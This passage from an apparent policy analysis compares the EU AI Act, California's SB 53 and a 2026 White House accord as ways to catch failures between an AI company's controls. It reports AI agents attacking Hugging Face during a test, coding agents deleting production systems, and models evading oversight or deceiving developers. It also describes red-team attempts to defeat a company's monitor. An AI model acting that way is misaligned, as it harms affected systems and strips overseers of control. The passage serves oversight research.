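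The most obvious difficulty is access, because a company would be letting outside investigators handle unreleased models and trade secrets, and investigators can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. There is some precedent for managing this risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for a report it published in May, which documented 44 incidents.

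Others doubt that such investigations would be independent. The company decides which investigators to invite, what they may see and whether to invite them again. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts, and one summary those models produced understated how malicious an agent's actions had been. These are good reasons to distrust an investigation that a company can limit, but they favor giving investigators stronger rights of access over leaving the company to investigate itself.

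For failures between teams, the proposal's main weakness is that it focuses on why the model misbehaved. Retraining experiments could explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why on-call staff let the run continue in June or why the response leaders never heard about the message board. The staff interviews METR wants could answer those questions if investigators had a mandate to ask them. The Cyber Safety Review Board had such a mandate when it examined Microsoft, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

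### The EU AI Act

Contracts, standards and invited investigations all depend on companies' agreement. Laws can impose duties without it. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and a voluntary accord with the White House show how far current rules go. Whether they would prevent a seam failure depends largely on whether they make someone responsible, apply to agents that a company uses internally, and cover the connections between controls.

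The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and put their name on it, and deployers, which use it. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must manage risks and design the system to keep logs and let a person interrupt it safely. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider if it appears to pose a risk. Under the timetable EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, these duties apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

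The Act comes closest of the three to requiring a responsible person. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority," and a provider must set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. But the Act does not require one person to answer for all the controls, whereas the Market Access Rule in effect does, through the chief executive's annual certificate.

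It also covers some connections. A provider's documentation must explain how the system interacts with other software, and the provider must agree in writing with most component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. The rules on logs are weaker: provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, but nothing requires a common identifier that would let an investigator join the two sets.

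High-risk duties apply to systems that a company builds for its own use, so an employer's internal hiring agent would be covered. Many other agents fall outside the high-risk list, probably including the retailer's refund agent and the coding agents that deleted production systems. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release.

Separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the accompanying voluntary code, developers specify who oversees, manages and checks those risks. But these duties apply only when a company places a model on the EU market, so they would probably not have covered OpenAI's research model, which the company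 never intended to release.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around its oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

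The law does not require a company to name an individual responsible for all this. The framework must describe internal governance practices, but the company decides what they are. A more useful provision against structural secrecy is the anonymous reporting channel that these developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a manager stops a warning, as Reinartz did before Challenger's launch, an employee can still get it to officers and directors through this channel. However, the channel is slow, and the employee has to recognize that the matter is serious enough to report.

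Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it might not have qualified, and the message board in May almost certainly would not have. The law also does not require developers to test their controls together.

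### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is about how companies organize their controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The first is a set of controls on models during training and deployment, including measures to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

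The signatories set deadlines on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
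| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Because the accord covers training as well as deployment, it would apply to tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's aim that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." The accord assigns duties to teams and committees but does not specify who can stop a run.

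The board committee is the accord's most promising feature for finding seams because it hears from the people who run the controls, the internal team that checks them and the auditor. But what it finds depends on what the team and the auditor examine. If both only confirm that the sandbox, the monitors and the credentials each work as intended, the committee will receive two reports that no control has failed, and neither will show whether an alert about one control would lead anyone to stop the run.

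The accord is also voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding." It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. In May 2026, the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* noted that no federal framework required independent assessment of AI companies' internal use of agents. The accord creates an expectation of such assessments, but the law still does not require them.

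| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes a person responsible | Partly: deployers must assign overseers for high-risk systems | No: the company describes its own governance | No: duties fall on teams and a board committee |
| Reaches internal use | Yes for high-risk uses, but generally not testing before release | Yes, for catastrophic risks at large developers | Yes, at the six signatories |
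| Covers connections between controls | Partly, through documentation and supplier agreements | Not explicitly | Not explicitly, though one committee receives all the reports |

### Whether broad duties only produce paperwork

Critics of broad duties can point to Knight Capital, where signed statements did not reveal that the risk limit could not block an order. A requirement for "adequate" governance encourages the same kind of paperwork, because a document is the easiest way to show that governance exists. Under the accord, a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, whatever the auditor later finds. Paperwork also takes time from people who could be testing controls, and smaller companies have fewer such people. Staff may write less candidly about weaknesses if they expect regulators or opposing lawyers to read their reports.

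Narrower duties would not solve the problem. If a regulator lists ten controls, a company can install all ten and never check whether they work together. A regulator also cannot list every seam in advance, because each company divides its work differently and keeps changing how it does so. Knight had also broken the Market Access Rule's specific requirement for automatic limits, so its paperwork is weak evidence that the broad duty was useless.

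Published commitments can also give outsiders something to enforce. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

Requiring test results as well as descriptions would answer the critics better. Outsiders can already produce such results. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. A test of seams would cover more than the monitor. The accord's auditors could plant a harmless but forbidden action in a live evaluation without telling the staff, then record which team noticed, whether the warning reached someone with the authority to stop the run, and how long the run took to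 stop.
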